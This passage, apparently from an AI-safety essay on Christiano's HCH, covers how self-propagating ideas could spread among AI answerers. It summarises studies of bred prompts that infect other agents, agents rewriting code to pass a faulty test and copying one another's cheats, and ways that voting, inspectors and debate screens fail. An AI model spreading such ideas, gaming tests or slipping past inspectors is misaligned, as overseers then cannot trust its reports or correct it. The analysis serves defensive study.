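In longer chains of 20 steps, the wording had time to evolve without anyone selecting it on purpose. The researchers tested the surviving versions on new agents. For two of the four actions, some versions infected more agents than the original had. The successful changes included crediting a named agent, which made the text look more legitimate, and replacing blunt commands with a softer tone. This supports Wentworth's claim that selection among messages can make them more persuasive even if no one intends it. However, the researchers had removed all other files to make the changes easy to track, and they started with text that already spread well.

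### What stopped the spread

The most effective defense was a paragraph in the agent's character file that warned about ideas that try to spread themselves and advised refusing any request to do something and pass it on. With this warning, none of the four actions spread. The researchers then bred new prompts to beat the warning in agents running Claude Haiku 4.5. After 15 generations and more than 150 attempts, no prompt had spread beyond the first agent it reached, and the one subtle version they singled out persuaded that first agent only about 5% of the time. In many meetings, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to delete the idea.

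Hugh could easily get a warning like this. But this one worked so well partly because every successful prompt had to ask openly for repetition, so a rule against such requests caught them all. The same rule would catch the warning about aid and institutions, but also some honest caveats.

Inspecting messages for suspicious content wouldn't catch a bias that spreads without any request. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) prompted one of six agents with text unrelated in meaning to the concept they wanted to promote. The resulting bias weakened as it passed through the network but didn't disappear in either of the two layouts. The preferences were trivial, such as a liking for a particular animal. Still, Steiner's moods and framings may be closer to this kind of bias than to an open request.

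In the chain experiments, agents with a coding task also spread ideas less than idle ones, mainly because infected agents worked on their project files and didn't mention the idea. Agents with a blank character file were the easiest to infect. Hugh always has a question to answer, so he should be harder to infect than an idle agent. This protection is weaker if the idea is relevant to his question, because he can then pass it on while answering it.

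Resistance varied a great deal between models, and general ability doesn't explain the differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune in the chain. Even when the researchers put the idea into its character file, it removed the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted nearly as well unless its character file was blank. But GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible to the action prompts as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A model's resistance to one kind of idea is therefore poor evidence that it will resist another kind.

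There is little sign of contagion outside the laboratory so far. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had tens of thousands of them at its peak. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 1.4 million of its posts and found about 2,000, after removing a large spam campaign, that tried to get other agents to repeat something. In nearly every case, one account or a handful of accounts had written most of the copies. The clearest attempt depended on seven accounts that posted on the same schedule, and the copies stopped when those accounts did. A few other agents had obeyed the request, but no others seem to have picked it up from them. A mock religion lasted slightly longer, perhaps because human users took an interest in it.

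The researchers also built their own small version of such a network and failed to breed any post that spread past the first reader by persuasion alone. Agents distrusted posts more than direct messages, and other posts diluted the idea. This is reasonable evidence that open requests for repetition die out among strangers on a busy site. But the search of Moltbook was for such requests, so it would have missed a shared framing. Hugh's situation is also very different, because his replies come from copies of himself whom he has asked for help rather than from strangers.

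### Ideas that nobody planted

Agents also develop shared habits without help from researchers. Papadopoulos and colleagues mention an early example, Project Sid (2024), a large Minecraft simulation in which agents passed on cultural and religious traditions.

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez et al., 2024) studied the effect more systematically, using chains like those described earlier but with language models in place of people. The researchers tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became. Small biases that hardly show in a single output could build up along the chain and pull the texts towards particular values, or attractors, which were stronger for toxicity than for length. If HCH behaves similarly, knowing that answers stayed within a length limit would be little help in judging how far their tone had drifted.

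The best-known attractor appears when two copies of Claude talk to each other without a task. Anthropic, which develops Claude, called it the "spiritual bliss" attractor state in the system card it published with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Bowman and Fish of Anthropic, the interviewer said that two Claudes settle, after enough turns, into something resembling Buddhism or Eastern mysticism. They thank each other at length, speak in abstract spiritual terms and exchange symbolic emojis.

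The reported frequency depends on what one counts. An online primer, *Claude 4*, says that Opus 4 entered this state in 90–100% of open-ended conversations, but that range may include any conversation that turned to consciousness, a much broader category. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later tests, describes 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of seven Claude models, in which the wording of the opening instruction varied. Consciousness was the most common topic for Opus 4 (about 35% of conversations) and Sonnet 4 (about 72%). The most common topic was performativity for the newer Opus 4.6 (about 46%) and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (about 50%).

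Conversations between copies of one model often drift to a particular subject, which changes when the developers train a new model. This fits Steiner's view that changing the system can remove an attractor, but it also suggests that another may take its place. The copies had no task, so the pattern is weak evidence of how often agents would drift while working on a question. The conversations also had no reader higher up in a hierarchy who could notice that something had gone wrong.

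Planted and spontaneous ideas can also reinforce each other. The prompts in *Mind Viruses* often mentioned resonance, consciousness and the need to persist, whatever belief they were meant to spread. These themes came mostly from the language model's own associations, although the researchers had suspected that selection favoured them. When the same model wrote new prompts without any selection, 96% of them mentioned consciousness or persistence, compared with 99% of the prompts bred by selection. The themes also seem to have helped somewhat, because harmful beliefs usually spread less well when the researchers removed these themes from the prompts.

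Misconduct can start without prompting as well. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that every correct program failed it. The rules forbade code written just to satisfy a test and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Among agents running the model gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before any of them could see what their teammates had done.

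Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, not to teamwork. The sentence said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the agents who worked alone but received this sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 team members who didn't receive it. One ordinary remark about procedure gave the same bad idea to almost half of a group of copies, which is quite different from a harmful idea occurring to one answerer in a million.

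Import AI (2026), a newsletter about AI research, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematical problems. Some agents learned to cheat, and the cheating suddenly spread. Other agents tried to stop it but lacked the tools.

### How many exposures it takes

In Vaid's teams, cheating spread between agents even though the cheats included no request to copy them. Each agent's code went into a record that the others could read, so an agent that copied a cheat also passed it on. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected.

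Vaid also varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, which lets us test the spread model's assumption that each infected reply has its own independent chance of persuading the reader. The last column of the table uses that assumption to predict the effect of three cheats from the effect of one.

| Model | No cheat in view | One cheat | Three cheats | Prediction for three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
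| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | nearly 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 89% |

The first example of cheating had most of the effect, and for gpt-5.6-terra the next two added much less than they would have if each example acted independently. Perhaps some problems made cheating hard or unattractive however many examples an agent saw. If so, the share of infected answers in a tree would level off below the value given by the formula, though the idea could still take hold easily.

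Vaid tested how far one cheater's influence reached by placing agents in networks of 256, where each saw the code of six neighbours without any label. One planted agent always cheated and 64 others were always honest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. When the honest agents posted warnings, the final share was 12%. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Whether a behaviour spreads widely or not at all can therefore depend on the problem, even with the same model and the same kind of network.

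Not every model copied the cheats it saw. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test each time. Vaid warns against ranking companies by this result, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models.

Cheating carried over to a new task much less when a fresh agent took over. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no cheat. Fresh agents that received only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, barely above that baseline. In HCH, every new question goes to a fresh copy, so a bad disposition would similarly have to be passed on through text.

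*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) measured how likely a model was to accept a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston when told how many of its ten peers accepted it. The probability followed an S-shaped curve: the first few endorsements had little effect, and then it rose steeply. A plausible claim needed three endorsements from experts to reach a 50% chance of acceptance, but more than nine from unreliable sources. Models told to be credulous accepted the claim after a single peer endorsed it, while models told to be sceptical never accepted it.

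The two results are compatible. One copy of a working program is enough because passing the test shows that it works, whereas a bare claim about the weather is supported only by the number and quality of its supporters. An idea in HCH could resemble either. A clever argument comes with its own supporting reasoning, while a worry about institutions may be persuasive mainly because it appears in several reports.

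A belief that needs several supporters to spread is hard to start and hard to remove. In groups of 30 simulated agents, Banerjee and Moghaddas added agents that always held a belief until the whole group agreed, then removed them. The group kept the belief, and the effect was strongest for implausible claims, which had needed the most pressure to take hold. The models were small, with three and seven billion parameters, and answered in one word. A careful person who can check a claim, for example by looking up a forecast, should be much easier to correct.

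Conventions can become entrenched in a similar way. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), agents met in pairs and tried to pick the same name from a list. The groups settled on shared names, amplifying the slight preferences of individual agents. The researchers then added a committed minority that always used the other name, to find how large it had to be to overturn the majority. They tested this in groups of 24 agents, or 48 for one model, starting from either a convention that agents favoured or one that they didn't.

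The amplification supports Steiner's expectation that groups exaggerate ordinary tendencies. But the agents had a reason to conform, because their aim was to match each other. Hugh's copies have no such aim unless his instructions lead him to treat agreement as a sign of quality.

### From groups of agents to a tree of Hughs

In the spread model with ten replies per reader, an idea grows if s, the chance that one infected reply persuades its reader, is above 0.1. The measured rates fall on both sides of this threshold. The bred prompts infected the next agent 55% of the time from a character file and 17% of the time from elsewhere. Warned agents gave in to the best prompt anyone found at most about 5% of the time, and some models never gave in. So s isn't a fixed property of an idea or a reader, and a developer could raise it above 0.1 or lower it below 0.1 with a paragraph of instructions.

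These rates also come from meetings between two agents, so s should be lower for someone with ten replies to read. In other systems, an outbreak can run out of targets. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of deliberate attacks, the reproduction number fell below 1 as the number of uninfected agents shrank. Targets can't run out this way in a tree where every reader is a new copy.

If Hugh needs several endorsements before he accepts an idea, the danger comes from ideas that are already fairly common. Suppose he adopts an idea only when at least three of his ten replies contain it. The idea will then spread only if it starts in more than about 13% of the answers at one level. An idea that starts in 1% will appear in about 0.01% at the next level and soon vanish, but one that starts in 15% will reach 18%, 26%, 51% and 95% over the next four levels.

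Readers like this would be safe from Wentworth's rare and catchy message, however deep the tree, but still vulnerable to a framing or mood that occurs to many copies at once, as Steiner describes. Vaid's sentence about accepted code led 44% of lone agents to cheat, far above the tipping point. Developers could cause something similar by accident if they gave every answerer the same instructions.

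No experiment has yet measured how often a harmful self-propagating idea would arise among answerers working on real questions. In these experiments, researchers deliberately bred the most infectious ideas, and the cheating occurred in tests with a deliberate fault. None of the groups split a question into parts and passed the answers back up a tree, so no model received an idea as the answer to a question it had asked. This could make a large difference, because people and models have more reason to trust an answer they requested than an unexpected message.

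It is also unclear whether better models will reduce spread. Some recent models resist these ideas well, but in these experiments infected and fresh agents usually ran on the same model. A more capable model may be both harder to persuade and better at persuading, and Papadopoulos and colleagues think it is crucial to learn which ability grows faster. In HCH, the writer and the reader are equally capable by design, so choosing a cleverer Hugh would make both more capable.

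## Whether answerers can catch one another's errors

So far, every reply in the tree has had one writer and one reader. But developers can easily make more copies of Hugh, so they could have several of them repeat each piece of work, inspect it, or argue about it before anyone relies on it. Extra readers are a good defence against careless mistakes, but less clearly against a self-propagating idea, because the checkers may fall for it too, and some of them have to read it before they can reject it.

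### Repeating the work and voting

Christiano proposed reliability amplification in 2016 because a team can fail more often than its members do, and this could happen again in every round of iterated amplification. If any one of ten answerers can spoil a task and each fails 1% of the time, the team fails almost 10% of the time.

A majority vote among three attempts counteracts this. If each attempt fails with probability q, independently of the others, at least two of the three fail with probability

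3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³.

With q = 0.1 this is 2.8%, and the smaller q is, the more voting helps. But voting has to remove more errors than teamwork adds. Suppose each round builds ten-person teams like the one above and takes the majority answer of three teams. A failure rate of 0.1% then falls to 0.03% after one round and 0.003% after two, while a failure rate of 1% rises to 2.6%, 13% and 86% over three rounds. The failure rate falls from round to round only if it starts below about one in 280.

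Christiano's own procedure is more complicated because open questions have many acceptable answers, so there may be no majority to count. Three answerers talk, and each makes a proposal. They then vote for every proposal they find acceptable, and the group picks at random among those with the most votes. If failures are rare, the main case to consider is one bad answerer with two good ones. If the good ones can't tell good proposals from bad, the group picks the bad one a third of the time, and overall it fails about as often as one person would. The method therefore depends on good answerers recognising good work at least somewhat better than chance. It also needs answerers of similar ability, since a much cleverer saboteur could persuade the other two to accept a bad proposal.

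All of this assumes that failures happen at random. Voting doesn't protect against an attack that works on every copy, and it makes matters worse when an input misleads most copies but not all. If a document misleads 70% of the copies who read it, it misleads a majority in a group of three about 78% of the time.

### What a majority does to a spreading idea

A self-propagating idea can be either kind of failure, depending on how it arises. We can use the spread model to see how much this matters. As before, q is the share of answers that carry the idea, b is the number of replies an answerer uses, and s is the chance that one infected reply persuades him. Suppose each sub-question goes to three copies and the reader sees only the majority's answer.

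Let c be the share of infections that all three copies have in common, for example because the idea is in a document they all consult. The other infections occur independently. The chance that the majority carries the idea is then

M = cq + (1 − cq)(3r² − 2r³), where r = (1 − c)q / (1 − cq).

Here r is the chance that a copy catches the idea separately when there is no common infection. M replaces q in the model's original formula. When q is close to zero, the terms in r hardly matter, so M is about cq and the reproduction number falls from b·s to b·s·c. The table shows the results for ten sub-questions and s = 0.2, which gives b·s = 2. As in the original model, the idea occurs spontaneously to one answerer in a million, and the numbers are only illustrative.

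| Share of infections in common (c) | Reproduction number of a rare idea | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Passes half of all answers at the 19th level |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | Passes half of all answers at the 32nd level |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | Stays rare unless about 12% of answers carry it |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | Stays rare unless about 19% of answers carry it |
| 0 | 0 | Stays rare unless about 22% of answers carry it |

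A rare idea dies out if c is below one half. But even at c = 0, when the copies share no infections, an idea takes hold once it is in about a fifth of the answers. Voting then helps the idea, because the majority outvotes the remaining clean answers. At c = 0, an established idea levels off at 88% of answers, compared with 84% without a vote.

Voting should therefore work well against Wentworth's stray message, which occurs to one copy in one branch and probably not to the two copies doing the same job. It should do little against the moods and framings that Steiner expects, since those come from Hugh's habits, which all three copies share. The copies also have to differ in some way for c to fall below 1, because three perfect simulations of Hugh, given the same question on the same morning, might write identical reports. To make the copies differ, developers could vary the wording of the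 question, the order of the documents, or the day in Hugh's life from which each copy starts.

In a literal tree, asking every question three times at each of ten levels would increase the number of answerers from eleven billion to about 600 trillion. Iterated amplification avoids this increase because each round only has to ask the trained model three times. But if the model has absorbed an idea during training, all three of its answers are likely to contain it, so c is probably higher when voting is done this way.

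A majority vote also throws out rare good ideas. If one copy in ten notices a real flaw in the data on nets, the majority will report it only 2.8% of the time.

A program can compare three estimates of what a net costs, but comparing three reports on small donors requires a reader. Suppose a fourth copy reads all three reports and writes the version that goes up the tree. If infections are independent, a rare idea has three chances to reach him. If he falls for it with probability t, the reproduction number becomes b·s·3t. With b·s = 2 and t = 0.2, this is 1.2, so the idea still spreads. He stops it only if t is below 1/6, and if t is above 1/3, he makes things worse than having no check at all. He is better placed to resist the idea than an ordinary reader, because he sees two clean reports beside the infected one. But the result in the table holds only if nobody has to read the outvoted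 reply.

### Talking before the vote

Christiano's three answerers talk before they vote, so each can spot the others' mistakes but can also adopt them. Researchers have measured both effects in *multi-agent debate*, in which language models answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again.

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked four models questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands?" They kept only the questions that an agent answered correctly alone. Three scripted peers then agreed on a wrong answer, such as Rome. Depending on the model, 8%, 25%, 39% or 90% of the agents switched to the wrong answer. With a single peer, at most 10% did. The models were fairly small, so the rates may not hold for the best current ones, but the 27-billion-parameter model switched more often than a 4-billion-parameter model from the same developer.

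The agents usually had their own first answer in view when they answered again. When the researchers hid it, the model that had given in least often did so 89% of the time instead of 8%. This suggests that, as a simple precaution, every answerer in HCH could write down a conclusion before reading anyone else's and keep it in view. The effect may be smaller for Hugh, who would remember his conclusion anyway.

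Ni and Zou also examined the agents' internal activity with a method that estimates which words a model is close to producing. Many agents that answered "Rome" had a detectable trace of Spain, though nobody in the conversation had mentioned it. The trace was clear in three of the four models when the first answer was visible, and it appeared in all four when the first answer was hidden or missing. The researchers treat the trace as a premise the model represents, which is weaker than a belief. Even so, it means that a unanimous group may agree less than its answers suggest, and a vote taken after discussion would not reveal this.

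Discussion also corrects many errors. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) compared ordinary debate with a version called DEAR, which trains agents to choose whose answers to consult and how to revise their own. All the agents ran on the same small model, Qwen3-8B.

| Questions | Correct minority gave in, ordinary debate | Correct minority gave in, DEAR | Wrong minority corrected, ordinary debate | Wrong minority corrected, DEAR |
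|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 43.3% | 12.5% | 65.2% | 84.2% |
| Harder mathematics | 51.4% | 18.3% | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| Science | 22.5% | 14.2% | 74.5% | 94.5% |
| Common misconceptions | 41.7% | 18.3% | 79.3% | 86.7% |

In ordinary debate, a wrong agent facing a correct majority usually switched to the right answer, but a correct agent facing a wrong majority also gave in between a fifth and a half of the time. DEAR improved both rates, so agents can become better at resisting bad arguments without ignoring good ones. However, these questions have known answers for the agents to train on, and it is unclear what could replace those answers for a question about the moral weight of future people.

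Discussion mostly strengthens whatever view the group started with, which is the same tipping-point behaviour as in the voting model. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that began in a correct majority ended up correct more than 97% of the time with every model, but the models differed a lot in how well they recovered from an incorrect majority. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) warns that discussion may lead agents to agree unanimously on a wrong answer.

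The copies may get most of the benefit without talking to one another. According to *Minority Sentinel* (2026), earlier work by Choi and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between debate and independent answers when both used the same method of combining answers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) reports that Choi and colleagues attributed much of debate's apparent gain to the initial vote. If that holds for HCH, developers could keep the copies apart and lose little accuracy, at least on questions with answers short enough to tally.

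### Inspecting how an answer came about

Reviewing a transcript of everything an answerer read, asked and wrote is a stronger check than a vote, which compares only answers, because the transcript shows how he reached his. Udell suggests having a second copy examine each answerer's transcript and cutting off any branch that shows signs of bad faith.

Christiano has a similar plan, in which HCH screens its own work with three checks and a vote. According to the Alignment Newsletter, the helpers who carry out each check first look for the best argument that a transcript is problematic, then decide in light of that argument whether it is. These helpers are answerers too, and their own work goes through the same screening.

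This design avoids two of the difficulties with voting. The question has a yes-or-no answer, so a program can count the votes. The checkers also treat the transcript as untrusted, whereas an ordinary reader assumes a reply comes from a helpful colleague. Someone checking whether a text promotes its own spread may notice things that someone looking for the price of a net would miss. The language-model agents that resisted infection after a short warning had in effect been asked to check for this kind of text.

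But the inspector in this scheme has to read the dangerous text, and usually more of it than the original reader would have. The reader would get only a page on small donors, but the inspector also gets the book that convinced the page's writer. An inspector who falls for the idea can do less harm than an infected answerer because he passes on only a verdict. He can still approve text that carries the idea, though, and the idea can also spread through the written argument that the first part of the check passes to the second.

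In the model, an inspector who catches a share d of infected replies cuts the reproduction number of a rare idea to b·s·(1 − d). If b·s = 2, he has to catch more than half of them to bring that number below 1. For an idea that persuades Hugh every time he reads it, b·s is 10 and the inspector has to catch more than 90%. But an idea that persuasive is also the kind another Hugh is most likely to approve.

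Inspection also changes which ideas survive. In the earlier example, the warning about aid and institutions has a mild version with s = 0.12 and an alarming version with s = 0.24. Suppose inspectors catch 80% of the alarming warnings but only 10% of the mild ones. The alarming version's reproduction number falls from 2.4 to 0.48, so it disappears. The mild version's falls from 1.2 to 1.08, so it keeps growing. Inspection would greatly slow the growth, but the remaining warnings would look harmless to a careful reader.

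Inspectors who already share an idea are a bigger problem, because they can cut off people who disagree with them. Suppose a fifth of answers contain the warning, and a fifth of inspectors reject any estimate that ignores institutions as negligent. The share of accepted answers that contain the warning rises from 20% to about 24%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Inspectors need the power to stop a bad idea, which the objecting agents in Google DeepMind's experiment lacked, but that power is dangerous when the inspectors are wrong.

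A program might be able to check a branch for capture without anybody reading the argument. It could apply the usual test, running the branch again with altered data, and flag the branch if the recommendation stays the same when it should change. The test at least doubles the computation and works only for questions with facts to alter. A careful copy might also notice that the altered figures conflict with his other sources.

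### Debate as a screen

William Saunders, an alignment researcher, suggested to Udell that developers might screen a question before an answerer reads it. Two AI systems would argue before a human judge about whether the question was too manipulative to look at. In this kind of *debate* each side tries to win, whereas the agents in the experiments above all tried to find the right answer.

Debate is attractive because the judge may need to see very little. One debater might claim that the third sentence of a message tells the reader to warn his superior. If the other denies it, the judge can read that sentence alone. In theory, with perfect play, debate can let a judge who has time only for short checks settle any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Each side has an interest in pointing to the exact step where the other goes wrong, so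 the judge doesn't have to examine the rest.

A screen like this should be good at catching open requests to pass something on, and crude threats. A despairing tone or a slanted framing is harder to catch, because it can run through a whole page without any one sentence being at fault. The debaters would have to show the judge most of the page for him to see the tone.

One commenter on Udell's paper objected that a debater's winning move is to convince the judge by whatever means work, which is the very problem the screen is supposed to solve. If developers train debaters to win, they will be selecting for text that sways a human judge. The screen would then protect the answerer by exposing the judge to arguments that may be more persuasive than the original message. A debater could even quote the message's most infectious line in its case.

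A false alarm can be hard to refute as well. Suppose one side claims that any careful person who read the message would turn against the people he serves. The judge can't test this safely, so he will probably reject the message. That is tolerable if developers can do without many harmless questions, as Udell thinks they can. The judge's verdict is again too short to pass the idea on.

### Different people instead of copies

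All these checks work better if the checkers have different weaknesses, but the evidence suggests that language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

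Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even when their designs and developers differed. This may be partly because accurate models fail only on tricky questions, where one wrong option is especially plausible. If so, they would still be poor at catching each other's errors on those questions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy. It builds on a simpler one, called error consistency:

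k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions, and they agree on 82%. If instead both are wrong on 7% of questions, they agree on 94%, which gives a k of about 0.67. The second model would then be right on only three of every ten questions that the first got wrong, compared with nine if the errors were independent. The researchers' own measure also depends on which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly.

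Researchers found that models used as judges favour models that make similar mistakes. A large Qwen model judged a much smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a more capable Llama model 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The bias remained when the researchers allowed for accuracy, and it extended beyond models from the same family. An inspector with this bias would tend to approve reasoning from answerers that share its mistakes, which is the reasoning that most needs checking.

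Shared errors can also make a vote wrong when the models are quite different. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The best model is a hard standard to match, because developers often don't know in advance which one it is. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 exam problems that all 37 models answered incorrectly, and on some of them every model chose the same wrong answer. A few of these may be errors in the answer key.

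Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another far more than people's do. If a plan replaces Hugh with fifty different people but a single model imitates all fifty, the imitations could agree on things the real people would have argued about. How much the imitations differ would probably depend on how much data the model has about each person. The answers models give when they aren't imitating anyone are only indirect evidence of how varied the imitations would be.

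These studies mostly measure factual mistakes, and susceptibility to a self-propagating idea may be different. In the experiments with planted ideas, some models passed on a prompt more than half the time, while others never did. If people differ that much, a mixed group could protect much better against capture than against shared ignorance.

How developers arrange the group would also matter. Suppose Hugh accepts an idea from an infected reply with a chance of 0.38, and his colleague Ruth accepts it with a chance of 0.02. If each post in a tree with ten sub-questions goes to one of them at random, the average chance is 0.2 and the reproduction number is 2, the same as for copies of one person whose chance is 0.2. If Hughs and Ruths fill alternate levels, the share of infected replies grows by a factor of 3.8 at a level of Hughs and shrinks to a fifth at a level of Ruths. Over two levels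 it shrinks to 76% of its former size, so the idea dies out. The same arrangement would stop an idea that Ruth was likely to accept and Hugh was not, but it wouldn't stop one that each accepted with a chance of 0.2.

### Keeping the branches apart

Even people who think differently can lose that advantage if they hear too much from one another too early. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, showed this in computer models published from 2007 on. His simulated scientists choose between an established method and a new one that may be better. They see their own results and those of their contacts, and work on whichever method looks better. If everyone sees all the results, a run of bad luck with the new method can make the whole community abandon it, and then nobody collects the results that would correct the mistake. If the scientists have fewer contacts, some keep testing the new method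 for longer. Communities with fewer contacts are more likely to settle on the better method but take longer to do so.

Suppose, for example, that a good method has a 20% chance of an unlucky first trial. If five groups all rely on the same trial, they have a 20% chance of all giving the method up. If each group runs its own trial before hearing from the others, the chance that all five are unlucky is about 0.03%, but they do five times the work. Other philosophers later found that Zollman's effect is mostly limited to hard problems, where the methods are close in quality and there is little evidence. Those are probably the problems people would want HCH for.

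Weak HCH starts from a good position in this respect, because the copies who study nets never hear directly from the copies who study small donors. A worry that starts in one branch can reach the other only through someone above them both. Strong HCH has less of this separation because answerers can put one another in touch, and Kosoy's notebook has almost none because every copy begins by reading the same document.

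Developers could keep the branches separate and still allow discussion by having each branch finish its work and record its conclusion before it sees any other branch's results. But branches would then repeat one another's work and good ideas would spread more slowly, and a developer racing a less careful rival may think this would slow him down too much.

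## Whether short and varied questions stop ideas from spreading

An inspector can reject a harmful text only after reading some of it. Christiano's plan for security amplification would avoid that exposure by cutting questions into pieces so small that no answerer reads enough to be harmed. The plan relies on the fact that dangerous arguments are usually long. It is hard to think of six common words that could change a reader's purpose in life the way a manifesto can.

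### Pieces too simple to harm anyone

Suppose the simplest attack on Hugh scores 40 on a scale of complexity, and he can do all his work with questions that score 25 or less. The group splits every question that scores 40 or more into pieces that score below 40. No attack scores that low, so each piece is safe for the copy who reads it. Together, the copies can handle a text that would have turned any one of them against the people he serves if he had read it whole.

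An attacker now needs a text that does harm despite the splitting. Such a text should be more complex than an attack on one person, and therefore harder to find. Developers can then treat the group as a single answerer that is harder to attack, and build a group of such groups. Christiano hopes that after enough rounds, the simplest attack will be too complex for anyone to find.

For this to work, developers need a way to split questions and a way to measure their complexity. They also have to show that splitting keeps producing simpler questions until it reaches a basic level, that every question at that level is safe, and that individually cooperative people will also cooperate as a group. Splitting questions doesn't help ensure the last condition. Selection among ideas could stop the group from cooperating even if nobody ever read an attack.

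### What makes a question simple

Christiano measures a question's complexity by how likely it is to come up when nobody means any harm. He imagines picking a question at random by some well-meaning method. He might type random characters 5% of the time and ask about an event in his own life 2% of the time. Half the time, he picks a random question and then takes one of the sub-questions that come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces question Q, the question's complexity is

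k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, complexity is measured in bits. A question that comes up once in a thousand draws has about 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a million draws has about 20.

This definition lets us work out when a sub-question is simpler than the question it came from. Suppose that every question has N sub-questions, and that the sub-question Q′ could have come from any of the parent questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on. The random process takes the sub-question route half the time, and from each of these parents it picks Q′ with probability 1/N. So

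µ(Q′) ≥ [µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …] / 2N.

If N is 16, we divide by 32. A sub-question with only one possible parent may then be up to five bits more complex than that parent. With 32 equally likely parents, it is at most as complex as each of them, and with more than 32 it is simpler. So for a sub-question to be sure of being simpler than its parent, someone who sees only the sub-question must have less than a one-in-32 chance of guessing the parent. Since 32 is 2⁵, this means each sub-question must discard about five bits of information about its parent.

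"How long does a mosquito net last?" could come from the charity question, a health ministry's budget, a dispute over an advertisement or a student's essay. If it has a thousand equally likely parent questions, it is at least 31 times as probable as any one of them, which makes it about five bits simpler. "How long does a net last, if a donor with $100,000 wants to do the most social good?" includes details that identify its parent, so the calculation no longer guarantees that it is simpler than its parent.

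Varied questions help when many different parent questions could produce the same sub-question. An attacker who controls the top question then has to act through sub-questions that many innocent questions also produce, which leaves little room for a tailored message. Ten rewordings of one distinctive question don't provide this variety.

Christiano is sure that this isn't the right definition and expects to find a better one. He thinks it will require splitting questions so that any small set of sub-questions could have come from a much larger set of parent questions. The argument would fail if a small cluster of questions came only from one another, because splitting one of them would produce another that was no simpler.

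The measure also works much better for attacks than for self-propagating ideas. "How will this affect institutions?" could come up under almost any question about policy, charity or business, so it counts as simple. The more topics an idea can come up under, the simpler it is by this measure. Steiner's attractors are an extreme case, because many different messages lead to the same few attractors. Splitting questions into smaller ones won't remove an idea like this, since it is already one of the small pieces.

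Because the question about institutions is simple, testers who draw questions at random will come across it early. But a tester looking for attacks checks whether the reader stops cooperating. Someone who starts to worry after reading this question will still be honest, helpful and willing to take correction, so the question will pass the test.

### How much testing could show

Christiano made a rough estimate of how many questions developers could check for attacks. He had in mind a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who had heard about every known danger. One person who writes a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce two million. He guesses that people who look for attacks on purpose would find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would. If the rate were 50 times as high, ten people would find as many attacks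 in a year as 100 million random questions would.

He would be surprised if a search of this size turned up an attack on a careful person, and if it did, he thinks developers could probably strengthen the person against it. He feels fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions (about 27 bits on his scale) contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He doesn't know where in between the attacks would begin. These figures are his intuitions, and nobody has run the search.

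Even if 100 million random questions contained no attack, the true rate could still be as high as three in 100 million, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, more than 300 of the eleven billion answerers in the charity tree would encounter one.

Developers could get a firmer guarantee by allowing only 100 million different inputs and testing them all. At 30 seconds each, this would take about 400 years of full-time work. A large organisation could divide that among its staff, but no organisation could test 10³⁰ inputs.

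### Limits on what an answerer may read

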